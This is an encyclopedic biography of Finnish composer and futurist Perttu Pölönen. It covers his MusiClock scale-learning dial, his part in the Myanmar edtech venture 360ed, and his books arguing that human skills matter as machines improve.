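# Perttu Pölönen: Finnish composer, inventor and futurist

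## Education and career: from music student to futurist

Perttu Pölönen (born 1995) is a Finnish composer, inventor, author and public speaker. He became known as a teenager for MusiClock, a dial for learning musical scales and chords that won him a first prize in the European Union Contest for Young Scientists in 2013. He trained as a composer at the Sibelius Academy in Helsinki, took a technology course in Silicon Valley in 2016, and helped found 360ed, an education venture in Myanmar. Speaking then became his main work. He has also written three books. *Perttu Pölönen*, from his literary agency, Ahlback Agency, lists them under 2020, 2021 and 2023.

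Event organisers usually bill him as a futurist, meaning someone who speaks or writes about possible futures for a living. The title requires no qualification. Academic futures research is a different occupation, in which scholars study possible futures with stated methods and publish the results for other scholars to criticise.

### Musical training

Pölönen grew up in the Finnish countryside as the youngest of four children, in a family with no business background, according to Finnish Music Quarterly's *Learn music around the clock* (2016). He has played the cello since he was four, as he recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Perttu Pölönen* (2018), and he also learned the piano. He began composing at 13. He also won the Finnish under-15 championship in triple jump and for a time expected to make sport his profession, as he recalled in an interview with Koivisto, *I am fascinated by the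 fact that disruption creates more than it destroys* (2020).

Pölönen found music theory the dull, hard part of his training, and at 15 he began MusiClock as a way around it. At 18, while still at school, he founded a company to develop the device, which he ran with his brother. His business career therefore started before his university studies or at the same time.

The dates of those studies are only partly clear. In June 2016 he was studying composition part-time at the Sibelius Academy, the music academy of the University of the Arts Helsinki, to leave room for the company. He had his composition degree by August 2019, when a magazine profile appeared under the misspelt title *Outsmarting the Mahines*, so he must have graduated between those dates. His biographers give neither the year he enrolled nor the level of the degree. The Finnish country-promotion magazine thisisFINLAND (2022)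 places his graduation before his time in Silicon Valley, but the 2019 profile places it after. The 2016 article supports the later graduation, since he was still enrolled that June.

Little of his composing is on public record. The only documented works are the backing tracks he wrote for the MusiClock app, which pupils improvise over. The app fits the tracks to the scale a pupil has chosen, so the melody sounds right from the start. Interviewers and speaker bureaus regularly call him a classically trained composer without naming a concert piece, a performer or a venue. He told Koivisto that his music is "seemingly simple", a response to a hectic time, and that he dislikes having several things tangled together. Without scores or recordings, readers cannot judge how well this describes his music.

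Pölönen gave his reasons for not staying within music in *It is the best time in history to be an artist*, a column for his university's annual report. He compared himself with Mozart, who had to spend weeks in a carriage to play at a neighbouring court, whereas a composer can now put a recording online and sell concerts on the other side of the world. He also argued against the idea that art demands complete dedication. Technology, science and business had given him more ideas for his art than anything else, he wrote, and when he got stuck it was because too many people around him thought as he did. By then he had set up four businesses, though accounts of his career name only two, the MusiClock company and 360ed.

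### Singularity University

The second of those businesses came out of a stay in California. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation, runs courses on fast-developing technologies and their possible uses but does not grant degrees. Pölönen attended its Global Solutions Program on a scholarship in 2016. In a podcast interview from late 2020, Viima's *Skills of the Future (and Current) Innovators with Perttu Pölönen*, he described it as a ten-week course at the NASA Ames Research Center for about 80 people from some 40 countries. His team then joined Launchpad, an eight-week follow-on programme, which kept him in California from June until November or December. His later biographies describe this stay as "five months". When speaker bureaus write that he "graduated from Singularity University", they mean these two courses.

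Participants heard experts forecast developments in their fields, studied global problems, and had to develop a venture. Hla Hla Win, a teacher from Myanmar who took the same course, told The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news outlet, that each idea was supposed to affect a billion people within ten years.

These technologies were the ones that Singularity and its alumni call exponential, meaning that their power doubles at short intervals while their cost falls. The 2019 profile of Pölönen lists artificial intelligence, virtual reality, 3D printing, drones and autonomous vehicles. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 1 each year reaches 11 after ten years, while one that doubles each year reaches 1,024. People who expect next year's gain to match last year's will badly underestimate growth by doubling, and much of Pölönen's early speaking material is about this difference between expected and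 actual growth. The label "exponential" suits some of the listed technologies better than others. Engineers can check whether the number of calculations a chip performs per dollar doubles, but self-driving cars have no single comparable measure.

Pölönen said in 2019 that the climate problem calls for technologies "ten times better" than existing ones, because small improvements would not be enough.

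He says he was the programme's youngest participant, and has called it a turning point that taught him to think bigger. Many of the views he met there were "quite biased", he told Koivisto, and arguing with them sharpened his thinking. The more he learned about the technology world, the more it frightened him. He says he became convinced during this period that societies need to become more humane as their machines improve, which later became the theme of his first two books.

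### 360ed in Myanmar

Win had arrived at Singularity with a problem she had faced since 2008. She had trained as a teacher in Iowa and gone home to Myanmar, where one teacher might lecture 80 pupils at a time. She tried to interest colleagues in lessons built around the pupils' own questions, but she recalls in Harvard Kennedy School's *Teaching in Technicolor* that they could not picture what she meant. Flying them abroad to see such lessons would have cost far too much, but virtual reality could show them one instead. A teacher puts on a headset, which can be a cardboard phone holder, and looks around a filmed classroom as if sitting in it.

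According to Singularity University's *Mixed Reality and the Future of Education*, she founded 360ed on this idea with Pölönen and Laurent Boinot, a Frenchman who had already built a business in corporate education. A later biography, the World Economic Forum's *Win Hla Hla*, names her husband as her co-founder instead. Accounts from the first years support the version with the three classmates. Boinot was already speaking as a co-founder before the launch, and in 2017 The Irrawaddy described the other two founders as an educator and "a Finnish tech expert", although Pölönen had been a composition student the year before.

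The venture launched in January 2017. Its first plan, reported in Su Myat Mon's *Pilot project seeks to apply virtual reality to education*, was to offer open online courses in English and Burmese, virtual visits to classrooms around the world, and a place for teachers to share lesson plans and videos. Pölönen's documented contribution dates from this phase, when Win told The Irrawaddy that her Finnish co-founder was filming classrooms in Finland. Her team cut such footage into three- to five-minute clips, added narration, and asked the teachers who watched them what they would have done in the same situation.

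The number of teachers the films reached is uncertain. The National's *Children in Myanmar on a virtual reality voyage* (2017) reported that 360ed had used virtual reality to let Myanmar teachers attend training courses in Japan and Finland. But *Teleporting Teachers*, the company's application to MIT Solve, a programme for social ventures, described the virtual-reality training as still a prototype about a year later. The company hoped to begin with about 20 teachers of elementary English and follow with groups of up to 80. It had good reason to present its progress favourably in the application, so this more modest account is more believable.

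By then 360ed was making its money from augmented reality apps, which lay a moving or three-dimensional model over a real page seen through a phone's camera. A pupil can point the phone at a picture in a chemistry book and see the molecule from all sides. The company employed 60 people and had sold around 15,000 sets of flashcards for the alphabet, biology and chemistry, mostly through schools and supermarkets. Singularity University also reported that Myanmar's government had contracted the company to supply an app to 1.3 million students. In early 2021, about 150,000 students were using 360ed's apps.

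Pölönen's biographies mostly call 360ed a non-profit, from Eisenhower Fellowships' *Perttu Pölönen, Finland* in 2017 to OEB's conference biography, *Perttu Pölönen*, in 2021. In its MIT Solve application, however, the company ticked "For-Profit", planned to charge teachers 10 to 15 dollars a month, and expected to make a profit. Win and most reporters call it a "social enterprise", a term that covers businesses with a social purpose. On this evidence, 360ed was a company, and "non-profit" describes its aims better than its legal form.

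The army seized power in Myanmar on 1 February 2021. Win closed the business for three weeks and put new apps on hold because her staff could not rely on the internet, as Beh reported in *Everything is uncertain* (2021). The pandemic had already forced her to cut a fifth of the workforce. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Digital Innovation Award*, she describes soldiers outside the family's home after the coup, flight to a refugee camp at a monastery, and eventually a move to the United States. About 200 families were living in the camp, and their children had no means of study other than 360ed's apps, most of which work offline once downloaded.

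The company survived the coup, after which Harvard Kennedy School put its reach at more than 400,000 students. In a later talk description, Singularity University gave a figure of over half a million learners and mentioned work in Southeast Asia and Rwanda as well. These numbers appear to come from Win and her company, and none of the accounts defines a user. ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, still listed her as chief executive in 2023. The Borgen Project's *EdTech and Poverty Eradication in Myanmar* named 360ed among the country's education start-ups in January 2026, but an advocacy blog is weak evidence of how active the company was by then.

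Pölönen went to Myanmar early on and has said that he learned a great deal there, above all that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself. But he had stepped back well before the coup. He told Viima that Win "took the lead" and that by late 2020 he himself was "only helping from afar". Win deserves far more credit than Pölönen for 360ed's growth and survival.

### Speaking as a profession

When he returned to Finland from California, Pölönen felt that he had something to share and began giving keynotes at conferences and company events. In 2017 he attended a conference on the future of work in Málaga, organised by Eisenhower Fellowships, an American exchange body for emerging leaders. He gave more than 100 presentations in Finland over the following year. In 2018 he received a Newcomer of the Year award at a Speaker of the Year gala in Helsinki, according to a bureau page headed *Perttu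 Pölönen*.

The same page lists the least certain item in his career, a job as "disruption analyst" for a management consultancy. Such an analyst would presumably advise firms on newcomers whose products or methods could overturn an established market. CSA Speakers' *Perttu Pölönen* makes the claim in the same words, but this adds no weight because both pages direct bookings to the same agency. Neither names the consultancy or gives dates. Pölönen told Koivisto that he had never worked for anyone but himself. A freelance contract would reconcile the two statements, but no one has described the arrangement, so the job is best treated as a claim by his agents.

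At first, Pölönen spoke largely in boardrooms and seminars. He told Viima that he wrote a book to reach people beyond these audiences, especially parents, and left out technical jargon for their sake. *Tulevaisuuden lukujärjestys*, later published in English as *Future Skills*, came out in early 2020, during a run of dozens of speaking events across Finland. Then the pandemic emptied his calendar within weeks. He planned an English edition, along with videos and podcasts on the book's themes, and finished a second book, *Future Identities*, which appeared in Finnish in 2021.

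Descriptions of Pölönen changed over these years. Finnish Music Quarterly called him a "music student" in 2016, and the column for his university described him as a "composer, entrepreneur and inventor". In 2021, OEB, an international conference on learning and technology, listed him as "Futurist, Inventor and Author" and mentioned his composing only in his biography. The biography also notes that he would rather use no title.

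Live events had returned by the time thisisFINLAND interviewed him for its 2022 issue. He had just come back from the Eurasian Media Forum in Kazakhstan, where he sat on a panel about the future of labour and education markets, and was leaving the next day for Austria to give a keynote on future skills at EuroSkills, a European competition for young people in skilled trades. The magazine said he gave hundreds of speeches a year. Even 200 would mean about four a week, and the magazine doesn't list engagements to check the figure against, but it fits the direction of the earlier count. He also spoke at universities. *Thought Leader's Talk by Perttu Pölönen*, a free event held by Aalto University's entrepreneurship programme, the Aalto Ventures Program, covered careers in a labour market without guaranteed jobs.

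## MusiClock: a dial for learning scales and chords

MusiClock, the invention that started Pölönen's career, dates from about 2010, when he was 15 and trying to learn music theory in a library from what Finnish Music Quarterly called mathematical grids. The presentation frustrated him, and he began to ask whether a learner needed staves, the five lines on which musicians write notes, or even pen and paper. He wanted a layout that players could absorb by eye and by hand, so he made a cardboard clock with the twelve notes of Western music in place of the hours and a turning disc on top.

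He told Viima that he had been naive enough at that age to think he could solve his problem by "reinventing music theory". He changed how learners see the theory without changing the theory itself.

### How the dial works

Each piano key plays a note, which is a sound of a particular pitch. The step from one key to the next, counting both black and white keys, is a semitone. The note names repeat after twelve keys, so the thirteenth key has the same name as the first and sounds like a higher copy of it, one octave up. Because the names repeat, they can be arranged in a circle.

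A scale is the set of notes, often seven, that a tune mostly uses. The major scale is the familiar do-re-mi, and it is named after its starting note, so C major begins on C. A triad is a chord of three notes, usually every other note of a scale. Transposing a scale, chord or song means moving all its notes up or down by the same number of semitones, as a choir does when a hymn is too high. The tune stays recognisable because the distances between its notes do not change.

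If the notes are numbered clockwise from 0 for C to 11 for B, the disc for the major scale leaves 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 11 visible and covers the other five. Turning the disc two places clockwise adds two to each visible number and gives D major. The 11 becomes 13, which is the same place as 1 on a circle of twelve. The same turn moves the C major triad from 0, 4, 7 to 2, 6, 9. Turning the disc seven places clockwise from C major gives G major.

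| Disc turned by | Places visible | Scale | Triad on the starting note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11 | C major: C, D, E, F, G, A, B | C, E, G |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 1 | D major: D, E, F sharp, G, A, B, C sharp | D, F sharp, A |
| 7 | 7, 9, 11, 0, 2, 4, 6 | G major: G, A, B, C, D, E, F sharp | G, B, D |

The same shape works for all twelve keys because every major scale follows the same series of intervals: 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 semitones. These add up to 12, which brings the pattern back to its starting point. In standard piano tuning every semitone is the same size, so the series can begin on any note. This regularity is hard to see on the staff, where E and F are as far apart as F and G, although E to F is one semitone and F to G is two. Pupils who work from the staff have to remember which sharps or flats each key needs, but with the dial they turn one disc instead.

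Minor scales have different gaps and need different discs. On the cardboard original, Pölönen put them on the back, along with the triads. In the version that MIT Technology Review described in 2018, each scale has its own disc, with a distinct colour and a cog-like shape whose teeth cover the unwanted notes. Pölönen said that users could also see how scales, chords and intervals (the distances between notes) are connected. For example, the table above shows that C major and G major differ in only one note, since C major has F and G major has F sharp. Users can also compare chords. If a pupil sets the disc to C major and takes every other visible note from D, they get D, F and A, which form a minor triad. Its gaps are three and then four semitones, while those in a major triad, such as C, E and G, are four and then three.

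The dial leaves out much of what a theory course covers, including rhythm. It does not distinguish a low C from a high one, so it cannot show which note of a chord is lowest, though this changes how the chord sounds. It also does not show whether to write a note as a sharp or a flat. Place 6 is F sharp in D major but G flat in D flat major, because a major scale uses each letter once, so a pupil who finds the right piano key may still write down the wrong name. The visible notes alone do not identify a scale, since C major and A natural minor share all seven notes and differ only in their starting note.

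Circular diagrams of notes are far older than MusiClock. Musicians have arranged the keys in a circle of fifths since the early eighteenth century, and twentieth-century theorists routinely drew the twelve notes as a clock face. Pölönen's contribution was to turn the circle into a teaching toy that physically covers the wrong notes, and then to build other tools around it. It is uncertain whether anyone had made such a masked dial before him, so claims that the idea was revolutionary deserve caution.

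Klamka, Wojnar and Dachselt later reached a similar design. Their *ScaleDial* (2019) is a cylinder with the twelve notes around it, on which pupils stack and turn caps for different scales and wooden pieces for four types of triad. Sensors detect the position, and the device lights up and plays the notes. The covered notes remain within reach lower down on the cylinder, so a pupil can hear how a note outside the scale compares, which a plain stencil does not allow.

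### The piano wheel, the fingering charts and the app

Pölönen also devised a tool to help pianists find the notes of a scale on the keyboard. It has had at least three names, probably for versions of one idea. He called it Pianoclock in *Musiclock*, his abstract for the American science fair ISEF, and described it as something to roll along the keys. In 2016 it was the Piano Scaler, a tiny tool that sat on top of the keys. By 2018 it was the Piano Wheel, a kind of rolling MusiClock on a handle. The keyboard repeats its pattern every twelve keys, so a wheel with a rim one octave long can mark the right keys in every octave.

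Pölönen added fingering charts to the clock for other instruments. They show flautists and trumpeters which buttons to press for each visible note, and string players and trombonists which positions to use. He thought back to learning his first scales on the cello, when such a reminder would have helped.

Taiste, a design and software company, made the phone app, starting with only a physical prototype. In UX Awards' *Musiclock*, Taiste explains how it kept the clock as the main control and added a piano keyboard that highlights the notes of the current scale. Each scale has its own colour, such as yellow for major and blue for the blues scale. The user picks one of eight scales and then a backing track, and turns the clock to choose the key, which also changes the key of the track. The app includes more than 1,000 charts for guitarists. It also has a staff, which restores some of the notation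 Pölönen had wanted to do without.

Pölönen told Finnish Music Quarterly that the app was for jamming and improvising, and that the wooden dial was better for teaching. However, a reviewer at the app review site TapSmart (2015) thought the app was excellent for education but limited for jamming, because it had only one sound, the on-screen keys were small and fiddly, and users could not record what they played. Some backing tracks reminded the reviewer of a cheap home keyboard.

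Staying within the scale avoids many of the notes that would clash with a backing track, but not all. Over a C major chord, a long F clashes with the chord's E, although both notes belong to the scale. Players still have to listen and think of a melody.

### The prizes

Pölönen had a wooden version by age 16 and wrote to a few companies about it, but he was too young and did not know how to proceed, he recalled in Nordic Startup News' *MusiClock*. In 2012 he won Innolukio, a Finnish contest for upper secondary school students. The next year he entered the European Union Contest for Young Scientists (EUCYS), which the European Commission set up in 1989 for winners of national science contests.

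The 25th contest took place in Prague from 20 to 25 September 2013. Entrants aged 14 to 21 submitted written descriptions of their research, and the jury interviewed them over three days. Pölönen competed in social sciences, a category he associated with psychology projects, and was amused to be presenting a clock among prodigies in chemistry, mathematics and biology. His project, entered as Music A' Clock, won one of three first prizes of €7,000. The others went to three Irish girls who had studied how bacteria affect plant germination, and to a British entrant who had built equipment for a genetics laboratory at home.

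Official counts of the entrants differ slightly. The Commission's press release, reprinted as EU Reporter's *25 years of bright minds*, gives 85 projects and 126 contestants from 37 countries. The organisers' later account, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, gives 83 projects and 124 contestants. The higher figures also appear in a Hungarian notice from ten days before the opening, NKFIH's *25th EU Contest for Young Scientists* (2013), so they look like registrations, and two projects probably dropped out before the judging. Of the projects that competed, 31 received a prize.

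Pölönen's project shared the top rank with two others, so his company and some journalists have since overstated the result by calling him the "grand prize" winner. He described the win as the turning point that allowed him to start a company, develop the app and patent the invention.

Prague is probably also how he got to ISEF, because corporate sponsors there gave trips to the American fair as prizes. His ISEF abstract is undated and mentions no award. He promised in it to "dramatically speed up the learning process" for people with no previous knowledge, but gave no test results.

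Slush, a start-up event in Helsinki, named Pölönen the most creative Finn in 2014, according to Taiste. In February 2017 the MusiClock app won the "Expressing" category at the Interaction Awards, run by the interaction design association IxDA. IxDA's *Musiclock* (2017) credits a team of six from Taiste and the Pölönen company, including both brothers. The app also won bronze at the UX Awards later that year, according to Eisenhower Fellowships.

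In 2018 MIT Technology Review put Pölönen on its European list of innovators under 35. One of the jurors, Pablo Silva, a music professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, praised him for bringing new ideas to a branch of teaching that Silva considered neglected and too traditional. His opinion carries some weight because he teaches in the field, but he cited no results from pupils.

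### The company and its plans

Pölönen and his brother Pietu, who had a background in business, ran their company, perTunes Oy, together. The company's own Gust profile, *perTunes Oy*, lists its founding date as January 2014. The Finnish accelerator KoppiCatch, where three of the five staff had a musical background, provided mentoring and seed money.

The app went on sale on 2 April 2015, according to AppAdvice's *MusiClock*. The company gave August as the launch date in its text for a start-up directory, Startup100's *MusiClock*. April is more likely, since the app had already reached version 2.3.1 when TapSmart reviewed it at the start of September. The August date may refer to a relaunch.

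Claims about MusiClock's sales grew from one account to the next. According to an early report, it was the top paid music app in Finland for seven days. By 2016 Pölönen was saying it had been the best-selling app in nine countries, though the company's own claim covers only paid music apps. A speaker bureau's page headed *Perttu Polonen* raised the number to "over 10" and dropped the word "paid". Even the company's narrower claim is weak evidence of income, because a chart ranking depends on how other apps in the category are selling at the time, and in a small country a modest number of purchases may be enough to reach the top. The company has published no sales figures.

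In May 2026 the app was still on sale for $8.99, up from $2.99 in 2015. Its App Store listing, *MusiClock*, showed an average of 3.6 out of 5 from 31 ratings. The developers last updated the app in October 2018, to fix problems with that year's version of Apple's operating system.

Pölönen wanted to combine the dial, the piano device and the app into a complete teaching method. By 2016 the company was marketing the wooden dial in Finland, and the Espoo Music Institute and several schools in the Helsinki region had tried it. A crowdfunding campaign was meant to pay for the Piano Scaler, but how much it raised is unknown. Two years later he was running pilots in Helsinki and Beijing. He wanted to focus on children aged five to ten and add animals, colours and stories to the lessons.

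He also planned to open a piano school in Singapore in 2019, where teachers would use his tools and method, and to open others in China and elsewhere if it worked. The dial is simple to copy, and when MIT Technology Review asked how he would protect it, he said that copying was a constant risk and that the company was moving towards schools so it could sell a service and franchises as well as products. This answer is surprising because his company and agents advertise a patent. They do not give a patent number or say which country granted it, and it is unclear whether the patent covers the dial, the piano device or both.

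The school probably never opened. In August 2019, the music teacher Topham (2019) told his podcast listeners in *A chat with Musiclock creator Perttu Pölönen* that Pölönen was still developing the method. When Pölönen spoke to Viima at the end of 2020, he described the whole product family in the past tense, and his later biographies mention no school in Singapore and no franchise. There is also no sign that the wooden dial or the piano wheel is still on sale. The dial reached some Finnish schools and the app reached the public, but the method and the schools seem to have stopped at or before the pilot stage.

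### Does it help people learn?

Pölönen's own evidence for the dial begins with his family and friends. He used it to teach a young cousin, who learned even the hardest scales after a few repetitions. He told MIT Technology Review that friends understood in 15 minutes what had taken him years. Because he taught people he knew and judged the results himself, he was likely to view them favorably. His friends also had someone beside them to explain the subject, which he had lacked when he started.

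The school pilots involved more people, but the only published results are impressions. Pupils and teachers were enthusiastic, according to Finnish Music Quarterly. Pölönen relayed a teacher's remark that children invented their own games with the dial and tried out random combinations on it. This is a good sign for a toy meant to make theory less forbidding, but it does not show how much theory the children learned. No one has published the number of pupils, the length of the lessons or any test scores.

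Independent teachers have praised the app more than the dial. In Color In My Piano's *App Review Musiclock* (2016), a piano teacher tried it with a pupil who was practising C major and found it a little more fun than a metronome. A colleague who replied had used it for several weeks, including with a pupil preparing for an exam, and reported that everyone enjoyed playing along. Topham used it to make scales more interesting and to accompany improvisation. These teachers had no evident stake in the product, so their praise is more useful than the endorsements collected by the company. One of those endorsements is from Ray Kurzweil, a co-founder of Singularity University, who called the dial "a clever idea" that could grow into a curriculum. But the teachers' praise was mostly for the backing tracks. It supports the view that accompaniment makes scale practice more pleasant, but it is little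 evidence on whether a circle teaches theory better than a staff.

No controlled study of MusiClock appears to exist. Pölönen tends to claim both that a beginner can play the right notes at once and that the beginner learns the scales faster, and a study would have to separate these claims. The first is true almost by design, because the dial displays the notes. The second could be false even if the dial works perfectly, since a pupil who always has the answer in view may never need to memorise it. But turning the same shape from key to key might teach the pattern behind all twelve scales, which a pupil could then rebuild without help. To find out, researchers could teach one group with the dial and a comparable group with the staff for the same number of hours, then test both without the dial a few weeks later, including on keys they had not practised.

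Pölönen also believes that music theory is one of the main reasons people give up an instrument, and that an easier start would keep more of them playing. Many teachers would recognise the problem, but he has offered no figures to support his view, and testing it would mean following pupils for years.

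## Future Skills: the argument for human abilities

Pölönen laid out his first book as a school timetable. The Finnish title, *Tulevaisuuden lukujärjestys*, means "timetable of the future", and each chapter is a lesson in what he calls human skills, such as compassion, curiosity and moral courage. He expects these skills to gain value as machines improve. The Finnish publisher Otava released the printed book in 2020, although its trade catalogue dates the audiobook to 3 December 2019. Viva Editions released the English translation, *Future Skills*, in the United States on 14 September 2021.

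The book sold well for its market. Koivisto reported 10,000 copies and a fifth edition in an article published in April 2020 and updated the following year. Pölönen's literary agency calls *Future Skills* an "instant bestseller" and lists rights sales in Albania, Hungary, Indonesia, Portugal, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. Rights sales do not always lead to translations, but the Portuguese publisher Bertrand lists one, *Competências para o Futuro*.

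### The twelve pairs and the extra lesson

Pölönen still uses the book's twelve pairs of skills in his talks. He lists them under the heading "Future curriculum" in slides also titled *Future Skills*, which he made for WorldSkills, an organisation that runs international competitions in vocational skills. In alphabetical order, they are:

- Communication and storytelling
- Compassion and honesty
- Creativity and improvisation
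- Critical thinking and interpretation
- Curiosity and experimentation
- Entrepreneurship and teamwork
- Moral courage and ethics
- Passion and character
- Perseverance and patience
- Problem solving and adaptability
- Technology and the future
- Well-being and self-knowledge

The agency advertises "12+1" skills. The extra one is love, which Pölönen puts in a thirteenth chapter called "After-School Detention".

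*Future Skills* opens with the chapter "Technology and the future", in which Pölönen says people will need to know the basics of artificial intelligence, robotics and synthetic biology as they now know how to use a phone. He also suggests that television news should cover the future as well as the weather. But in this chapter he most wants to train imagination. He asks readers how they would have explained Google to someone in the 1970s. Without words such as "search engine", they might have called it an "answer machine", and the listener would have said that no such machine could exist. He therefore warns against treating a failure to picture an invention as proof that it is impossible. The warning is fair, but it gives readers no way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and Pölönen applies it to time travel and immortality as readily as to drone taxis.

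Pölönen also questions what counts as natural. A beaver's dam changes the water level of a lake and the lives of other animals, yet few people would call it unnatural. He sees no clear line between the dam and an aeroplane or a computer cleverer than its makers. His comparison is a reply to people who object to a technology only because it is unnatural, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the technology is a good idea.

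He also tells how William Lee asked Elizabeth I for a patent on a knitting machine in 1589. She refused because it would put knitters out of work, and refused again after Lee improved it to knit silk. Pölönen mentions the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, as a case of fear and prejudice slowing an invention. But like the queen, the Luddites were worried about workers' livelihoods, and with good reason, since employers were using the machines to undercut their wages.

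His advice for "problem solving and adaptability" is easier to apply. In the book, he advises readers not to waste a good crisis. During the pandemic, he told Koivisto that people should ask whether they want their old arrangements back before rebuilding them. A reviewer for the Finnish blog Lukujonossa took away the idea that creativity does not come from complete freedom.

The agency quotes that review and two others, all favourable, as excerpts chosen to sell a book usually are. The blogger recommended the book as a graduation present for young adults. Marja Kasanen of Kollega.fi liked that anyone could learn the skills without a degree. Inari Juntumaa of Aikamerkki found the whole book pleasant and hopeful, and wrote that in it "the future seems easy", which she meant kindly but a sceptic could see as a fault. The agency also prints praise from an editor at the American publisher, who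 had an interest in the book's success. Readers on the bookseller Bookbot's website gave the book 3.9 out of 5, but from only 17 ratings. Independent criticism is scarce, and neither this book nor its successor seems to have drawn a detailed response from a labour economist or an education researcher.

Teachers have used the list. The City of Oulu's *Future Skills and Working Life* (2023) offers free teaching materials built around a 38-minute video lecture by Pölönen. On a worksheet, the city asks teachers to tick which of the twelve pairs they already teach, choose those most relevant to their subject and suggest how to add them to lessons.

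### From muscles to head to heart

Pölönen begins his argument with a short history of work. Farming and then factories relied on people's muscles until machines became stronger. Work then moved to offices, where people earned their living with their heads. Machines are now overtaking people at handling information too. He told The Debrief, in *The Future of Education is Not Math and Science* (2021), that the next step is "from the head to the heart", which he calls the human revolution.

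In *Sharpen your soft skills*, an interview for the Finnish paper machinery maker Valmet, Pölönen grants that machines analyse huge amounts of data better than any person. But he says they cannot interpret context or cope with badly defined information, and that they lack the unspoken knowledge of culture and manners that people pick up from one another. He told The Debrief that a computer has no character and no childhood. He therefore thinks people should leave the data to machines and develop the abilities machines lack. The Valmet article supports this division of labour with unnamed research on business-to-business pricing, in which the best results came from letting software price ordinary orders and experienced salespeople price unusual ones.

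The next step in the argument is economic, and Pölönen mostly takes it for granted. When a machine can do one part of a job cheaply, the remaining parts can become more important. An accountant whose software does the sums can spend the day advising clients, and clients may then choose the accountant who listens best. But a skill that machines lack may still be common among people. Care workers patiently comfort people all day and earn little in most rich countries, so human skills could become more respected without becoming better paid.

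Two of his other reasons do not depend on what machines lack. The first is that some skills last. In *Outsmarting the Machines* he recommended problem solving, communication and storytelling because people have needed them throughout history. When he was 21, he asked a well-known futurist in Silicon Valley what to study, expecting to hear synthetic biology or blockchain, and the man suggested philosophy or art. He tells this story to Huhtinen in *The future of work calls for softness*, where he also gives the second reason, that the things that separate people from machines also make them happy. This may be the best case for his curriculum, because if curiosity and compassion make for a good life, schools should encourage them even if a machine someday does better at both.

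Schools would find this hard, as Pölönen admits. Teachers can mark grammar and mathematics right or wrong, but he asked Huhtinen what a test of patience would look like. He thinks that ranking pupils against each other will not work for courage or empathy, and says only that "we have to come up with something different". The task may be more feasible than he suggests, because the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested 15-year-olds in creative thinking in its 2022 PISA survey, though nobody has an equivalent test for moral courage.

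His practical suggestions are modest. He praised Finnish schools to The Debrief for giving young children little homework and sending them out to play after every lesson. In 2018 he told the head of the Finnish teachers' union that schools should do more to encourage visionary thinking, according to an essay on klubi.fi. He also asks what a school can offer that the internet cannot. In Myanmar he saw that free online courses might soon be better than local ones, but young people still had to attend a local school to get the certificate employers wanted.

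### Work, teachers and job titles

Pölönen told thisisFINLAND in 2022 that he expected jobs to split further into low-paid and high-paid sectors and the labour market to become more global. He also expected more people to run businesses with few or no employees, and one person to have several work identities. He thought everyone would have to take more responsibility for presenting their own skills, and that money would matter less in wealthy welfare states as people came to value their free time.

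He gave no dates or quantities for these forecasts, so nobody can properly judge their accuracy. They also fit poorly with his advice. A surgeon and a home carer both need compassion, but they are at opposite ends of the pay scale he describes, so compassion cannot determine where a worker ends up on it.

In about 2021, Pölönen warned against relying on coding or Mandarin, both sought-after skills at the time. He told Huhtinen that machines might write code "in the next decades" and would probably interpret speech before long. AI systems now do both routinely. He expected automated coding to take much longer than it did, which casts some doubt on the rest of his argument, because the abilities he considered safe may also be closer to automation than he thought.

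Teaching was one of them. He told thisisFINLAND that technology can show a teacher what children find difficult and what they already understand. He said it lacks the sensitivity of a teacher, who can read a child's body language, show interest and care, and recognise the best moment to explain something.

Pölönen's second book, *Tulevaisuuden identiteetit* (*Future Identities*, Otava, 2021), starts from the idea that if careers keep changing, a job title becomes a poor basis for a person's sense of who they are. The agency's page lists only a Finnish edition. Pölönen advises readers to describe themselves by what they contribute, and the identities he proposes include the inspirer, the crystalliser, the linker and the cross-pollinator. The Finnish description on BookBeat also includes the *mahdollistaja*, literally "enabler", which the agency translates as "expander". In the thisisFINLAND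 interview he added mediators, campaigners and unifiers, and described himself as someone who "brings colour, adds spice and clarifies the topic at hand".

This could help someone whose trade is disappearing. A laid-off journalist who thinks of herself as a crystalliser, someone who makes a tangled subject clear, may notice openings in teaching or public health that she would otherwise have missed. It is less useful to the person hiring her. Employers can infer from a title such as nurse or electrician what training someone has had and often that they hold a licence, but anyone can claim to be a linker. Pölönen recognises this difficulty and asked thisisFINLAND how applicants could prove that they solve problems creatively or have a sense of humour, but he still wants employers to look at skills before diplomas.

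### From Google to ChatGPT

Pölönen often puts his argument as a question: "What can I get from you that I cannot get from Google?" This was the title of his talk at *TEDxEBSHelsinki*, an online event that Estonian Business School organised on 10 June 2021 under licence from TED, the American non-profit known for short talks. According to the organisers, he spoke about the value of human interaction and said that people must create and co-operate together to succeed in a fast-changing world. His American publisher used a version of the question to sell *Future Skills* that September, and Aalto Ventures Program used another to announce his talk there.

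In the WorldSkills slides, he asks what he can get from a person that he can't get from ChatGPT. The slides are undated, but they must be later than November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot. They are almost certainly from his keynote in Dubrovnik on 14 October 2025. WorldSkills Europe describes the keynote's theme as human skills in an AI-driven era in *Dubrovnik hosts the global stage for skills during WorldSkills General Assembly 2025* (2025). WorldSkills also stores the slides next to another speaker's presentation from the same conference, Zisimos's *The role of TVET in navigating geostrategic workforce shifts* (2025).

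The question is harder now that it names a chatbot instead of a search engine. A search engine finds what other people have written, so in 2021 a person could answer "a story" or "an idea of my own". A chatbot, however, can write a story and suggest many ideas on request.

Straight after the ChatGPT question, Pölönen shows the words "Body Taste Trust". Their position suggests they are his answer, but he does not explain them on the slides. "Body" may mean physical presence and skilled hands, which would suit an audience from vocational education. "Taste" probably means judging which of many possible results is worth having. "Trust" refers back to an earlier slide, where he says fake material made with AI is reducing trust worldwide. He may have added the three words for this talk, since they do not appear in *Tekoäly*, an undated Finnish presentation on AI that opens similarly. The twelve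 pairs follow, so he has kept the old curriculum as well.

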